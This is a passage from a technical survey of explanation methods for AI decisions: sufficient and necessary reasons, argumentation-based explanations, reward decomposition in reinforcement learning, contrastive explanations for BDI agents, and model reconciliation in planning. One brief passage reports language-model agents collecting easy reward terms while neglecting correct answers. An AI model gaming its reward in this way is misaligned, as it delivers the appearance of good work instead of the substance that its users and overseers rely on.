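A set of facts S is sufficient if the decision stays the same whenever the facts in S keep their actual values, whatever values the other facts take. A sufficient reason is a sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any fact were removed.

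Darwiche and Ji illustrate this with a program that handles college applications. It considers an applicant's score on the SAT, a standard admissions test, along with their grade point average (GPA), which is low, medium or high, and whether they passed an essay and an interview. One applicant scored below 1450, has a medium GPA, and failed both the essay and the interview. The program rejects the application, and there are two sufficient reasons for this:

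- {SAT below 1450, GPA medium, interview failed}
- {essay failed, interview failed}

Joining them with "or" gives the complete reason. Both contain the failed interview, so the complete reason simplifies to

interview failed **and** (essay failed **or** (SAT below 1450 **and** GPA medium))

and then, by distributing the "or", to

interview failed **and** (SAT below 1450 **or** essay failed) **and** (GPA medium **or** essay failed)

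Each of the three conditions joined by "and" gives a necessary reason: {interview failed}, {SAT below 1450, essay failed} and {GPA medium, essay failed}. The guarantee holds only if at least one fact in each set stays true.

The necessary reasons are the useful ones for an applicant who hopes to reverse the decision. Passing the interview would be enough, as would raising the SAT score and passing the essay. For the third set, the program would accept the applicant with a high GPA and a passed essay, but would still reject an applicant with a low GPA and a passed essay, for a different reason. Darwiche and Ji prove that every necessary reason can be altered in at least one way that changes the decision, but when a fact has more than two possible values, the reason doesn't specify which alteration works.

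Each kind of reason determines the other. A necessary reason is a minimal set of facts that includes at least one from every sufficient reason, and vice versa. *Why this and not that?* (2025) describes this duality as well established, but warns that it relates explanations of a single case. The duality does not answer a user's questions about how one case compares with another.

A sufficient reason applies to cases beyond the one it explains. If failing the essay and the interview guarantees rejection, the program cannot accept anyone who failed both, and one such acceptance would prove the explanation false. A user cannot draw a comparable inference about other patients from the rescue robot's partial explanation.

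Sufficient reasons omit what counted against the decision. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) describes a program that admits anyone who passed an entrance exam and also has good grades, work experience or a previous application. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are poor. His two sufficient reasons are {exam passed, applied before} and {exam passed, work experience}. His grades appear in neither, so they don't appear in the complete reason. Greg would learn from the complete reason every combination of his qualifications that guaranteed him a place, but not that his poor grades counted against him.

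A single sufficient reason can also hide a bias that the full list would reveal. Another of Darwiche and Hirth's programs requires good grades and at least one of three things: a passed exam, being male, or coming from a rich hometown. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. Her sufficient reasons are {good grades, exam passed} and {good grades, rich hometown}. If the college gives her only the first, she gets a true and sufficient explanation of her admission but no hint that the program favours the rich. The second reason proves that it does. Among women with good grades who failed the exam, the program admits those from rich hometowns and rejects the rest. Lisa's admission was fair in the sense that she would have been admitted wherever she came from.

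Darwiche and Hirth use "necessary" differently from the 2022 paper. They call a fact necessary if it appears in every sufficient reason, and they prove that changing exactly one such fact always changes the decision, though changing several at once may not. One of their formulas behaves like a lamp with two switches that lights when the power is on and the switches agree. When the power is on and both switches are up, the only sufficient reason contains all three facts. Flipping one switch turns the lamp off, but flipping both leaves it on.

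### Why the full list can be unusable

Suppose a college requires competence in 20 subjects and accepts either an exam or a portfolio in each. It admits an applicant who has both in every subject. This decision has only 20 necessary reasons, one per subject. But a sufficient reason includes either the exam or the portfolio for each subject, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, sufficient reasons. Each one is true and guarantees admission without including any redundant facts.

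Darwiche and Hirth compute the complete reason without listing the sufficient reasons. They translate the program into a logical circuit of a suitable form, then derive the complete reason in time proportional to the circuit's size, however many sufficient reasons there are. In the college example, the complete reason is a formula with 20 short conditions. A computer can test this formula for bias, again without listing the sufficient reasons.

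Darwiche and Ji counted the reasons for decisions on real data, using classifiers they had learned or compiled by 2022. For a decision tree trained on census data, a decision had on average about three sufficient reasons and six necessary ones. For a tree trained on the gisette dataset, the averages were 3,288 sufficient reasons and 32 necessary ones. Those averages exclude decisions for which the program could not list all the sufficient reasons within a minute, including 486 of the 1,000 gisette decisions. When the program looked only for the shortest sufficient reasons, the number of decisions on which it ran out of time fell from 2,222 to 37, out of 13,963 in the whole study. But a user would still face about 95 shortest sufficient reasons for a gisette decision on average.

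The size and readability of a complete explanation depend on its form. The rescue robot's complete explanation grows with the number of arguments the robot stored, and its designer could show all of it as a diagram. A list of sufficient reasons can double in length each time the program accepts one more alternative qualification. The complete reason loses no information and may be compact, but the user has to read a logical formula. Necessary reasons were far fewer than sufficient reasons on the gisette data but more numerous on the census data, so they are not always the shorter list.

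Agents that act over time can have infinitely many sufficient reasons. In *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems*, Frenkel and Rutman Moshe (2026) treat the events in a system's history as the facts of the case. In their example, a program shares a resource between two users. It grants every request from user 1, and once user 1 has made a request, it never grants the resource to user 2 again. Both users request the resource at every step, forever. User 1's request at the first step is enough by itself to guarantee that user 2 never gets the resource. Any one of user 1's infinitely many requests is enough to guarantee that user 1 gets it at some point.

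Frenkel and Rutman Moshe replace the endless list with a property of the history, here that user 1 makes a request at some time. They prove that there is always exactly one most general such property, which corresponds to the complete reason in the college example. Testing whether a proposed reason is sufficient still takes a lot of computation. The problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows moderately with the size of the input.

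### The cost of a short explanation

If the user cannot read the full list, a program could give the shortest sufficient reason instead. A program can quickly find some sufficient reason for a decision tree's output by starting with all the facts and dropping them one at a time, as long as the remaining facts still guarantee the decision. This reason may not be the shortest, because the result depends on the order in which the program drops facts. If it drops the failed essay from the application first, it will end with the three-fact reason and miss the two-fact one.

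Finding the shortest reason is much harder. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reviews earlier proofs that the task is NP-hard for decision trees and even harder for neural networks. NP-hard means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. This difficulty complicates the usual advice to prefer decision trees because people can interpret them. *Why this and not that?* finds that answering its contrastive questions, posed in propositional logic, is about as hard as finding the shortest reason for a neural network's decision.

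Strict guarantees also tend to make explanations long, because they must hold even for combinations of facts that may never occur. Many researchers therefore look for a set of facts that preserves the decision with probability at least δ, say 0.95, when the other facts vary as they usually do. Setting δ to 1 restores the strict definition.

Under the weaker requirement, adding a true fact to an explanation can weaken its support for the decision, which matters when some facts favor the decision and others count against it. Suppose a bank's program grants every loan unless the applicant has debts and no guarantor. Suppose also that half of applicants have debts and, independently, half have a guarantor. The probability of approval is 0.75 for an applicant about whom nothing is known. Learning that the applicant has debts lowers it to 0.5, and learning that there is also a guarantor raises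 it to 1. Under the strict definition, adding facts never weakens a guarantee, so superfluous facts can be removed by dropping facts one at a time. That method fails with probabilities, and Bassan and colleagues report that even finding a set with no superfluous facts is then NP-hard for decision trees.

When the probabilities come from a fixed dataset, there are provably efficient ways to explain a model's general behaviour without superfluous facts, even if the model is a neural network. An efficient method can also find a general explanation whose length is within a constant factor of the shortest. For a single decision, it is proven that no efficient method can guarantee an explanation within any bounded factor of the shortest one's length. The rejected applicant is asking about a single decision, so the efficient methods for general explanations don't answer the question.

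### Necessary and sufficient arguments

Argument-based agents need different definitions because their explanations consist of arguments rather than input values. Borg and Bex call a set of arguments sufficient for accepting a target argument if a chain of attacks leads from each member to the target, no member attacks another, and the members together defend the target against all its attackers. An argument is necessary if the agent can never accept the target without it.

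The rescue robot's argument is that the man's fractured bone makes him severely injured, so he should go to hospital. Its only attacker is the argument that a fractured arm is not severe. Two other arguments defeat that attacker: a fractured bone is normally severe, and an open fracture is always severe. Either one is sufficient, so neither is necessary. Each sufficient set contains one argument, whereas the partial explanation contained seven. Both sets also leave out the fact that the fracture was in the arm.

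Borg and Bex call an argument necessary for the rejection of another argument if the rejected one would become acceptable without it. For example, if the robot had no argument from the open fracture, its remaining arguments about severity would tie, and one of the two preferred extensions would contain the rejected argument for sending the man to the shelter. The argument from the open fracture is therefore necessary for the rejection if "acceptable" means belonging to at least one preferred extension, but not if it means belonging to every one. The user has to know which of these standards the designer chose.

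The robot's other argument for the hospital, based on the open fracture, has no attackers. Since nothing needs to defend it, Borg and Bex's method returns no explanation, even though a user would want to hear about the fracture. This happens because the method uses the attacks between arguments, not the premises inside them. *Minimality, necessity and sufficiency for argumentation and explanation* (Borg and Bex, 2024) also covers structured arguments, which have visible premises and rules.

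A sufficient argument in this sense can still depend on other arguments. The general rule about fractured bones defends the hospital argument, but the robot might not accept that rule's conclusion without the argument from the open fracture. A strong explanation, as defined in Ulbricht and Wallner's *Strong Explanations in Abstract Argumentation*, must keep the target acceptable however many of the agent's other arguments are deleted. If the target must belong to every preferred extension, the argument from the open fracture is a strong explanation, but the general rule about fractured bones is not. Strong explanations can be smaller than extensions, but they are harder to compute. Niskanen, Mustonen and colleagues search for the smallest ones by translating the problem into logical formulas and running specialised solvers on them.

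### What a new fact can overturn

Deleting arguments tests an explanation only against the arguments the agent already had, but a new fact can add another. If the robot learns that the ward has already filled the new beds, that fact defeats K, and J and L then stop the hospital trip. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (2025) applies sufficiency and necessity to such updates, so that an agent can explain why its conclusion changed. It deals with arguments that have numerical strengths and can support as well as attack one another.

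An agent can also consider in advance which arguments might still turn up. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2022) calls an argument's status stable if it stays the same whichever of the listed uncertain arguments and attacks turn out to exist. An adviser can give final advice only once the status is stable, and even then an argument that nobody listed could change it. If the robot lists "the ward has filled the new beds" as a possibility, its conclusion that a bed is available is not stable, and it knows to ask the hospital whether the new beds are full. *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments* (2025) studies which uncertainties an agent should resolve to make the status of a whole set of arguments stable.

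If the man had weighed 90 kg, the rescue robot would have left him behind, even though all three facts in its printed partial explanation would still be true. Those facts are a supporting set, which doesn't guarantee the trip. Under the robot's rules, a set that did would have to include the open fracture, the man's weight of 70 kg, the delivery of beds, the high value of the trip compared with other goals, a plan for the trip, and the conditions for carrying it out. Only one of the three facts is on this list. When an agent's rules have exceptions, a guarantee has to cover every exception, which makes it longer and duller than the reason most people would give.

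For the applicant who failed both the essay and the interview, nothing else the program considers can lead to admission, not even a perfect SAT score or a high GPA. This holds as long as the program doesn't change and its record is correct. If the college recorded the interview result wrongly and corrects it, the program admits the applicant, because both sufficient reasons for the rejection include the failed interview.

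## Agents that choose by weighing numerical values

Many agents give each available action a number and take the action with the highest one, rather than accepting or rejecting arguments. The number is the sum of the agent's reasons for and against the action, so a designer who wants to explain the choice has to separate those reasons again.

### Splitting a total by type of reward

The usual model for these agents is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the agent takes an action in its current state, receives a reward (a number that may be negative), and moves to a new state, partly by chance. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Later rewards usually count for less, because the agent multiplies a reward that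 arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. In reinforcement learning, the agent estimates these values by trial and error.

Suppose the rescue robot learned to drive this way, and gives a value of 24 to the main road and 21 to a track along the river. These numbers tell the hospital coordinator which route the robot prefers, but not why. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, recover the reasons by keeping different types of reward apart. Designers often build a reward by adding up several quantities anyway. For example, the reward for an agent that played the video game Dota 2 had more than ten parts, including kills, deaths and net worth. If the reward is a sum of types, then so is the value:

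Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summed over every type c

Q_c counts only the rewards of type c. To compare two actions, the agent subtracts their values type by type:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

The full list of these differences is the reward difference explanation. A positive difference is an advantage of the first action, and a negative one is a disadvantage. For the robot's choice of route, the list might be as follows.

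| Type of reward | Main road minus river track |
|---|---|
| Early arrival | +6 |
| Smooth ride for the patient | +3 |
| Low risk of getting stuck | +2 |
| Energy use | −7 |
| Tyre wear | −1 |

The differences add up to 3, the gap between 24 and 21. The list is a complete explanation of the choice between these two routes because it contains every supporting and opposing reason that the agent valued. Unlike in the argument-based agents, no single reason defeats another. The agent resolves the conflict by adding the differences, and the advantages together outweigh the disadvantages.

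### The smallest sets of reasons that settle the choice

Five differences are easy to read, but an agent may have dozens. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a shorter version, the minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), which has a set of advantages and a set of disadvantages. To find the advantages, the agent first adds up the sizes of all the disadvantages:

d = Σ |Δ_c|, over every c with Δ_c < 0

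MSX⁺ = the smallest set of types whose differences add up to more than d

For the main road, d is 7 + 1 = 8. Early arrival is worth 6, so it isn't enough by itself. Adding the smooth ride gives 9, which exceeds d. Adding the low risk of getting stuck instead would give 8, which doesn't. The program can find the set quickly by adding advantages from largest to smallest until their sum exceeds d.

The disadvantages in the explanation have to show why the user needed to hear about each of those advantages. The agent works out how much would remain if it dropped the smallest advantage in the set:

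v = (sum of the differences in MSX⁺) − (smallest difference in MSX⁺)

MSX⁻ = the smallest set of disadvantages whose sizes add up to more than v

Here v = 9 − 3 = 6. Energy use is the only critical disadvantage, because its value of 7 is greater than v. The explanation therefore omits the risk of getting stuck and the tyre wear. The explanation is that the main road gets the patient to hospital sooner and more smoothly, which outweighs the extra energy.

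A coordinator who heard only about the early arrival and the smooth ride would not know that energy counted against the road. Someone who knew how the robot selects advantages could infer that the disadvantages came to at least 6 and less than 9, but not what they were. The coordinator might know that the hospital's charging point is out of order and that energy should have counted for far more than 7, but the list of advantages gives no reason to mention this. The list also makes the decision look safer than it was. The two advantages are worth 9 points, but the road won by only 3, and without the difference in comfort the routes would have tied.

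Even with both sets, the coordinator would calculate the wrong margin, 9 − 7 = 2, because the MSX shows which action has the higher value but not by how much. When one action is better in every respect, Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both sets empty. Taken literally, their formula would instead return the largest advantage, because d is 0 and the sum of an empty set, also 0, does not exceed it.

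### Assuming the worst about everything unsaid

Ten years earlier, Khan, Poupart and Black published a stricter version that shows no negative reasons, in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2009). They tried it on a program that recommends university courses and on one that prompts people with dementia while they wash their hands. Both programs are given the probabilities and rewards in advance and calculate the best action from them.

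Their explanations say how often an action can be expected to lead to some situation. The program fills in one of three templates:

- This action is the only one likely to lead to the situation about λ times, which is higher (or lower) than any other action.
- This action is likely to lead to the situation about λ times, which is as high (or low) as any other action.
- This action is likely to lead to the situation about λ times.

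The program uses the first template if the frequency λ is much higher than the next highest, which Khan and colleagues define as twice as high. It uses the second if λ is the highest or lowest by a smaller margin, and the third in all other cases. One explanation recommends two computer science courses because they are likely to lead to six completed courses by the final term "about 0.86 times", which is as high as for any other action. The frequency can exceed 1 if the agent can return to a situation. In the handwashing example, doing nothing is likely to lead to a state with no prompt about 12.71 times.

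The value of the recommended action is the sum of each situation's frequency multiplied by its reward. The program has to decide which of these products to mention. Khan, Poupart and Black, in *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies*, give the clearest statement of the test. If E is the set of situations that the explanation mentions, its value is

V_E = Σ λᵢ rᵢ (over situations i in E) + Σ λⱼ r_min (over situations j not in E)

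V_E is the value of the recommended action when every situation mentioned in the explanation, E, has its true reward r and every other situation has the lowest possible reward, r_min. The explanation is sufficient if V_E is still higher than the value of every alternative action, and minimal if no smaller set of situations is sufficient. A sufficient explanation is the numerical counterpart of a sufficient reason in logic, because the recommendation stays the same whatever rewards the unmentioned situations have. The user still has to take the values of the alternatives on trust.

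This pessimism can make the explanation longer. For example, a student might get 10 points for meeting each of two degree requirements and nothing for missing one. The recommended courses give a 0.9 chance of meeting the first requirement and a 0.8 chance of meeting the second, for a value of 17. The only alternative gives chances of 0.3 and 0.9, for a value of 12. If the program mentions only the first requirement, it must treat the second as missed. V_E is then 9, which is less than 12, so the program has to mention both requirements.

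The reward differences here are +6 and −1. The MSX of Juozapaitis and colleagues would give the first requirement as the only advantage the student needs to know, and the second as a disadvantage. Khan's program would present the 0.8 chance as part of the case for the recommended courses, although the alternative offers 0.9. The only hint would be the second template's description of this frequency as being as low as any other action's, which would leave out the 0.9. Juozapaitis and colleagues object to the worst-case assumption because an agent's preference depends on what it predicted about the disadvantages, not on the worst that could have happened.

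In practice, the explanations were still short. Of the 182 explanations that Khan and colleagues generated in the course domain, where the maximum was four items, 134 needed one item and 48 needed two. In 382 randomly generated handwashing situations, the program needed between two and six of a possible 19 items. Explanations were longer when the decision was close. The second-best course was worth on average 46% as much as the best when one item was enough, and 81% when the program needed two.

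### What students made of the course explanations

Khan and colleagues showed 37 computer science students at the University of Waterloo five recommendations each, three with explanations from the program and two with explanations from human advisers. The students gave 111 responses to the program's explanations. In 59% of these responses, the student could understand the explanation without any other information. In 76%, the student believed the explanation was accurate, and in 71%, the student said it gave them extra information that helped them decide.

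Students initially disagreed with the recommendation in 26 responses and changed their minds in nine. The study had no comparison group that received recommendations without explanations, so some of the nine changes might have come from reconsidering the recommendation rather than from the explanation. The study also did not test whether students who accepted a recommendation chose better courses.

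In 69% of responses, students wanted more information, mostly about their interests, their career plans and how hard the courses were, none of which the program took into account. A longer explanation of the same calculation could not have covered these. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can justify an action only from the given probabilities and rewards, and cannot show that those are correct.

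When asked which explanation was most convincing, 57% of the students chose the program's and the adviser's together, 32% chose the adviser's alone and 11% chose the program's alone. For ease of understanding, 65% preferred the adviser's explanation.

Students also kept asking why one action was better than another, especially when they had preferred a different course, so Khan and colleagues let the program fill in the same templates for the student's preferred action. In the example of the two requirements, this would show the 0.8 chance beside the 0.9, making clear the size of a disadvantage that the original explanation only implied.

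### When the parts misdescribe the agent

A split by reward type is only as good as the numbers in it. A learning agent updates its estimates after every step, moving Q_c(s, a) towards

r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′)

where r_c is the reward of type c that it just received, s′ is the new state and a′ is a next action. Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three learning methods that differ in which a′ they use.

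The first, HRA, uses the next action that is best for type c alone, so each component describes an imaginary agent that seeks only one type of reward. In a small grid world with cliffs, gold and treasure, the HRA agent stood directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its components predicted a gold reward for every move except the one that would take the treasure and end the game. An agent that sought only gold could have gone back for it, and one that sought only treasure could have taken it later, but the real agent did neither. Its explanation correctly reported the numbers behind its choice, but a user who read them as a forecast would have been misled.

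The second method, drSARSA, learns from the action the agent takes next during learning, including the random moves it makes to explore. Its components therefore describe an agent that performs worse than the one people will use, since designers normally switch exploration off after learning. The third, drQ, uses the next action with the highest total value across all reward types. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that its components converge to the correct values for the best policy if the agent stores a separate estimate for every state and action. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but in the grid world the network versions of drQ and drSARSA both ended up with almost no error, while HRA's error remained large.

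When the components are accurate, the method can expose faults in the reward itself. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained agents to land a simulated rocket, using a reward that included penalties for crashing and burning fuel, as well as shaping rewards for moving slowly or being close to the landing pad. Designers add shaping rewards only to guide learning. The rocket landed safely, but near the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most, the MSX consisted mainly of the shaping rewards for speed and distance. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a related problem in language-model agents trained on a reward that summed five terms. Points for behaving like a good agent were often easier to earn than the point for a correct answer, so the model could collect them while neglecting correctness.

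Some agents don't simply add their components. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, train an agent to predict quantities that people understand, such as future fuel use, and to calculate its values from those predictions with a neural network. They call an explanation sound only if the weighted differences add up exactly to the agent's preference:

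Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = Σ wᵢ Δᵢ

Each weight wᵢ is the average effect of a quantity as the predictions change gradually from those for b to those for a. Predictions that the agent made but didn't use would fail this test, even if they were accurate. Lin and colleagues also adapt the MSX, but they keep only the set of advantages, which makes the explanation partial again.

More recent work has made splits easier to produce but hasn't settled whether they are the right ones. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite the code of a reward function as separate, named components. A designer can check that the components add up to the original reward, but this check wouldn't catch a misleading name. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) splits the value of a player's action into three parts, including the value of shots and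 time with the ball in the attacking third, and uses weights set by hand. A coach can see how much each part contributed, but the split doesn't explain why a shot should count for that much.

### Timing and causes

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts ten works that explain an action by its expected reward and sixteen that explain it by the states it is expected to lead to. Other recent methods add information missing from a list of reward differences.

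Splitting a value by type doesn't show when each reward arrives. The road's energy penalty of 7 could fall in the first minute or be spread over the whole day, and the total would be the same. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) splits the value by time step as well as by type, so that a user can compare when two actions would bring each reward. The split has to stop after some number of steps H. If no reward is larger than 1 in size and the discount factor is γ, the part left out is at most γᴴ/(1 − γ). With 50 steps, that limit is about 0.05 for γ = 0.9 but about 60 for γ = 0.99, so an explanation has to cover many more steps when the agent gives more weight to distant rewards.

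In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) ask which parts of an agent's calculation could have changed its decision. They model the calculation as a network of causes, then alter its variables to see whether the agent would act differently. The variables can be rewards, probabilities, the values of future states or facts about the current state. A variable gets a higher responsibility score if more of its possible values would change the action, and a lower one if other variables would have to change too.

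In one of their examples, a robot has to go left or right. If it goes left, it has a 0.6 chance of heading for a goal worth −50 and a 0.4 chance of heading for one worth 80. If it goes right, it will almost certainly head for a goal worth −40. Ignoring small costs along the way, left is worth about 2 and right about −39, so the robot goes left. The method identifies two rewards as causes, the 80 on the left and the −40 on the right. It leaves out the −50, the main drawback of going left, because left would still be the better choice if that reward were −100, the lowest value allowed in the example. A reward difference explanation would show such a drawback. A causal explanation can thus omit a large reason against a decision when changing that reason alone could not have reversed the decision.

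Nashed and colleagues also asked about 200 people to watch clips of a simulated self-driving car and rank seven explanations by how well each would help someone understand it. Four came from their own causal method and three from older methods. The causal explanations based on the current state or on future states ranked highest, and Khan's reward-based method came sixth. For each kind of information an older method used, people preferred the causal version. But the older method based on the current state also beat the causal explanations based on rewards, so the kind of information seems to have mattered at least as much as the causal analysis. The researchers put all seven explanations into the same "because" sentence, so the ranking does not test Khan's templates. It also measures only which explanations people liked, so it does not show what they learned from them.

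Users can find a smaller explanation more sufficient than a larger one. In *CausalXRL* (2026), participants saw a causal graph of the agents' overall behaviour and smaller graphs for particular moments in a game. They agreed more strongly that the smaller graphs contained enough information to understand the agents, giving them an average rating of 4.38, against 3.75 for the overall graph.

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose a test that does not depend on ratings. They plan to break agents on purpose, give an AI coding agent one explanation method at a time, and measure how much of the lost performance the coding agent restores. Reward decomposition is one of the methods. They have no results yet, but they predict that at least one method will make some repair go worse than it would with no explanation. One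 planned fault is a data centre temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high. Reward decomposition might correctly show that the cooling agent was using energy to keep the servers safe, but lead the coding agent to adjust the rewards when the fault was in the sensor.

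## Selecting and staging reasons to fit the user's question

A complete explanation can contain dozens of reasons, many of them irrelevant to the user's question. A partial explanation is shorter because it leaves out every defeated reason. An agent can also shorten its answer by limiting it to one alternative, leaving out what the user already knows, or giving its reasons in stages. These methods can keep the opposing reasons that matter to the user, but only if the agent correctly judges which reasons matter.

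### Limiting the answer to one alternative

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, by Michael Winikoff, starts from a goal-plan tree, a diagram of an agent's goals and the ways it can achieve them. The main goal is at the top and the actions are at the ends of the branches. Under some goals, the agent must follow every branch, and under others it chooses one. A branch can have a condition that must hold before the agent can choose it. In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee and has this tree:

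- Get coffee (choose one)
  - Kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available (do all, in order)
    - Get a staff card (choose one: its own or a colleague's)
    - Go to the kitchen
    - Get the coffee
  - Office coffee, if Ann is in her office (go there, get a pod, get the coffee)
  - Shop coffee, if the agent has money (go there, pay, get the coffee)

Kitchen coffee is free but poor, office coffee is free and decent, and shop coffee is good but expensive. One day Ann is out, the agent has money, and both its own card and a colleague's are available. It fetches its own card and gets coffee from the kitchen. Someone asks why it fetched its own card.

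To answer, the program works up the tree from that action and collects three kinds of factor. Desires are the goals that the action served. Beliefs are the conditions that made the action possible and the failed conditions that ruled out other branches. Preferences explain why the agent didn't take other branches that were open to it. The full answer has six factors: three support the action and three rule out alternatives. If the user instead asks why the agent fetched its own card rather than a colleague's, the program keeps only two of these factors.

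| Factor | Role | Kept if the foil is a colleague's card |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wanted kitchen coffee | Supports the action | No |
| A staff card was available | Supports the action | No |
| It had its own card | Supports the action | Yes |
| Ann was not in her office | Rules out office coffee | No |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Rules out shop coffee | No |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Rules out a colleague's card | Yes |

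The program finds the lowest point in the tree that the action and the foil share, which here is the choice between cards. It drops the goals and conditions above that point because they apply equally to both cards. It also drops the choices the agent made higher up, such as kitchen over shop, and the conditions that only earlier actions needed. Winikoff assumes that a user asks about the first action that surprised them, so the agent's earlier actions need no explanation.

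The two-factor answer gives one reason for the action and one for rejecting the alternative, whereas a partial explanation would give only the first. But even the six-factor answer isn't a complete explanation. Both answers give the agent's preferences without the reasons behind them. Neither mentions that the shop's coffee is better, which counts against going to the kitchen. Winikoff notes that a designer can add those reasons by recording in the tree how each option affects what the agent values, such as quality or price.

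How much the filter removes depends on the foil. If the user asks why the agent fetched its card instead of going to the shop, the rules keep all six factors, because the two actions share only the choice at the top of the tree. The six include Ann's absence, which has no bearing on a choice between the kitchen and the shop. If the user doesn't name a foil, the program combines the answers for every valid one, meaning every action that could have started a different branch at some choice above the action in question. Going to the shop is a valid foil, so the user again gets all six factors.

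To measure the saving more generally, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees, each with at least 20 nodes and at most five levels. For every action in every tree, he compared the full answer with the contrastive answer for each valid foil. The contrastive answers could never be longer, because the filter only removes factors. Once full answers had more than about ten factors, the median contrastive answer stayed roughly the same length however long the full one became. Contrastive answers were also much shorter for two trees from a programming competition, one for a lift controller and one for a logistics system.

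A short answer is little use if the program picks the wrong foil. In one of Winikoff's scenarios, a robot flips a half-cooked pancake with a spatula and explains that it did so because it has a spatula. The program picked this reason for a user wondering why the robot didn't toss the pancake in the air. A user wondering why it flipped the pancake at that moment needed to hear that the first side was ready, a reason the filter had removed. When Winikoff showed people both answers, they preferred the full one in this scenario, and he suggests that the choice of foil may be why.

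Another scenario seems to have the same problem. A rescue drone has agreed to guide a first responder, but its battery is low, so it flies towards a charging station. The drone explains that it flew instead of charging because it had not yet reached the station. A responder waiting for help would be more likely to ask why the drone was not coming. The answer is the low battery, which the contrastive explanation omits. Winikoff recommends letting users name the foil themselves.

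### Correcting what the user believes

A decision can also puzzle someone who has a mistaken picture of the task. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat explanation as correcting that picture. Their agents are planners, programs that search for the lowest-cost sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. A planner's model lists the starting situation, the goal, and each action's requirements, effects and cost. If the user's model differs from the planner's, the user may expect a different plan and find the planner's choice wasteful or impossible.

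The robot explains its plan by giving the user a set of corrections, each of which is true in its own model. The explanation succeeds if the plan is as cheap as any other in the user's corrected model:

C(π, M) = C\*(M)

Here π is the robot's plan, M is the user's model after the corrections, C(π, M) is the plan's cost in that model, and C\*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in it. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation that meets this condition "complete", and the shortest one a minimally complete explanation. In this sense, an explanation is complete if it makes the plan look best to a particular user. It corrects the false belief that led the user to expect a different plan, but it need not include any opposing reason that the robot considered.

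Their example is Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm, which has to carry a block across a room. It must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before moving, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically. The robot therefore plans to pick up the block, tuck its arm, move, and put the block down. The user doesn't know these facts about moving and tucking, so they see no point in tucking the arm. The table shows how the plan looks to the user as they learn more, if every action costs the same.

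| What the user knows | Cheapest plan in the user's model | How the robot's plan looks |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three facts | Pick up, move, put down | One step too long |
| Moving requires a tucked arm | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | Best |
| Moving requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso | Pick up, tuck, lower torso, move, put down | Impossible |
| Moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking lowers it | Pick up, tuck or lower torso, move, put down | Tied for best |
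| All three facts | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | Best |

The minimally complete explanation is the single fact in the second row, that moving requires a tucked arm. But this explanation stops working if the user later reads in the manual that the torso must also be down. The plan will then seem to be missing a step, because the user doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso.

A monotonic explanation prevents such reversals. After a monotonic explanation, the plan must remain the best, or tied for best, whichever of the remaining differences the user discovers:

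C(π, M + D) = C\*(M + D) for every set D of remaining differences

This condition resembles the one for a sufficient reason, which guarantees a decision whatever the other facts are, but here the guarantee covers only true facts that the user has yet to learn. Chakraborti and colleagues' monotonic explanation for Fetch is the pair of facts in the fourth row.

That pair leaves a tie because, as far as the user knows, the robot could have lowered its torso without tucking its arm. The user could reasonably ask why it tucked the arm. The robot could instead explain that moving requires a tucked arm and that tucking also lowers the torso. This explanation is equally short, is also monotonic, and leaves no tie. Chakraborti and colleagues note that there can be several shortest monotonic explanations, but their definition doesn't favour the more informative one.

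### How much a robot can leave out

To find a minimally complete explanation, the program starts from the user's model and tries larger and larger sets of corrections until the plan is optimal in the corrected model. To find a monotonic explanation, it starts from the robot's own model, looks for the largest set of differences between the two models that can safely be left out, and tells the user the rest.

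Chakraborti and colleagues tested both searches on standard planning problems, using a correct model with parts removed at random to stand in for the user's model. In four block-stacking problems, each with ten differences between the models, minimally complete explanations needed two or three corrections and monotonic ones needed three to five. In problems about a planetary rover, also with ten differences, both kinds needed only one or two. In delivery problems with five differences, both needed four or five, so they could leave out at most one.

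The searches can be slow. In one block-stacking problem, finding the minimally complete explanation took about 18 seconds when the models differed in three ways and almost two hours when they differed in ten. The method also assumes that the robot knows the user's model and that the user can work out the optimal plan from it.

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), an empirical study with the same main title as the earlier paper, tested the idea with people. In the first of two experiments, participants played a robot in a damaged building and explained its routes to a teammate with an outdated map by marking corrections on that map. Twelve participants had to show that the route worked and was the best one, and most of their explanations listed every difference between the maps. Ten others had to do the same with as little information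 as possible, and mostly gave minimally complete explanations. People can therefore select reasons this way, but many did so only when asked to be brief.

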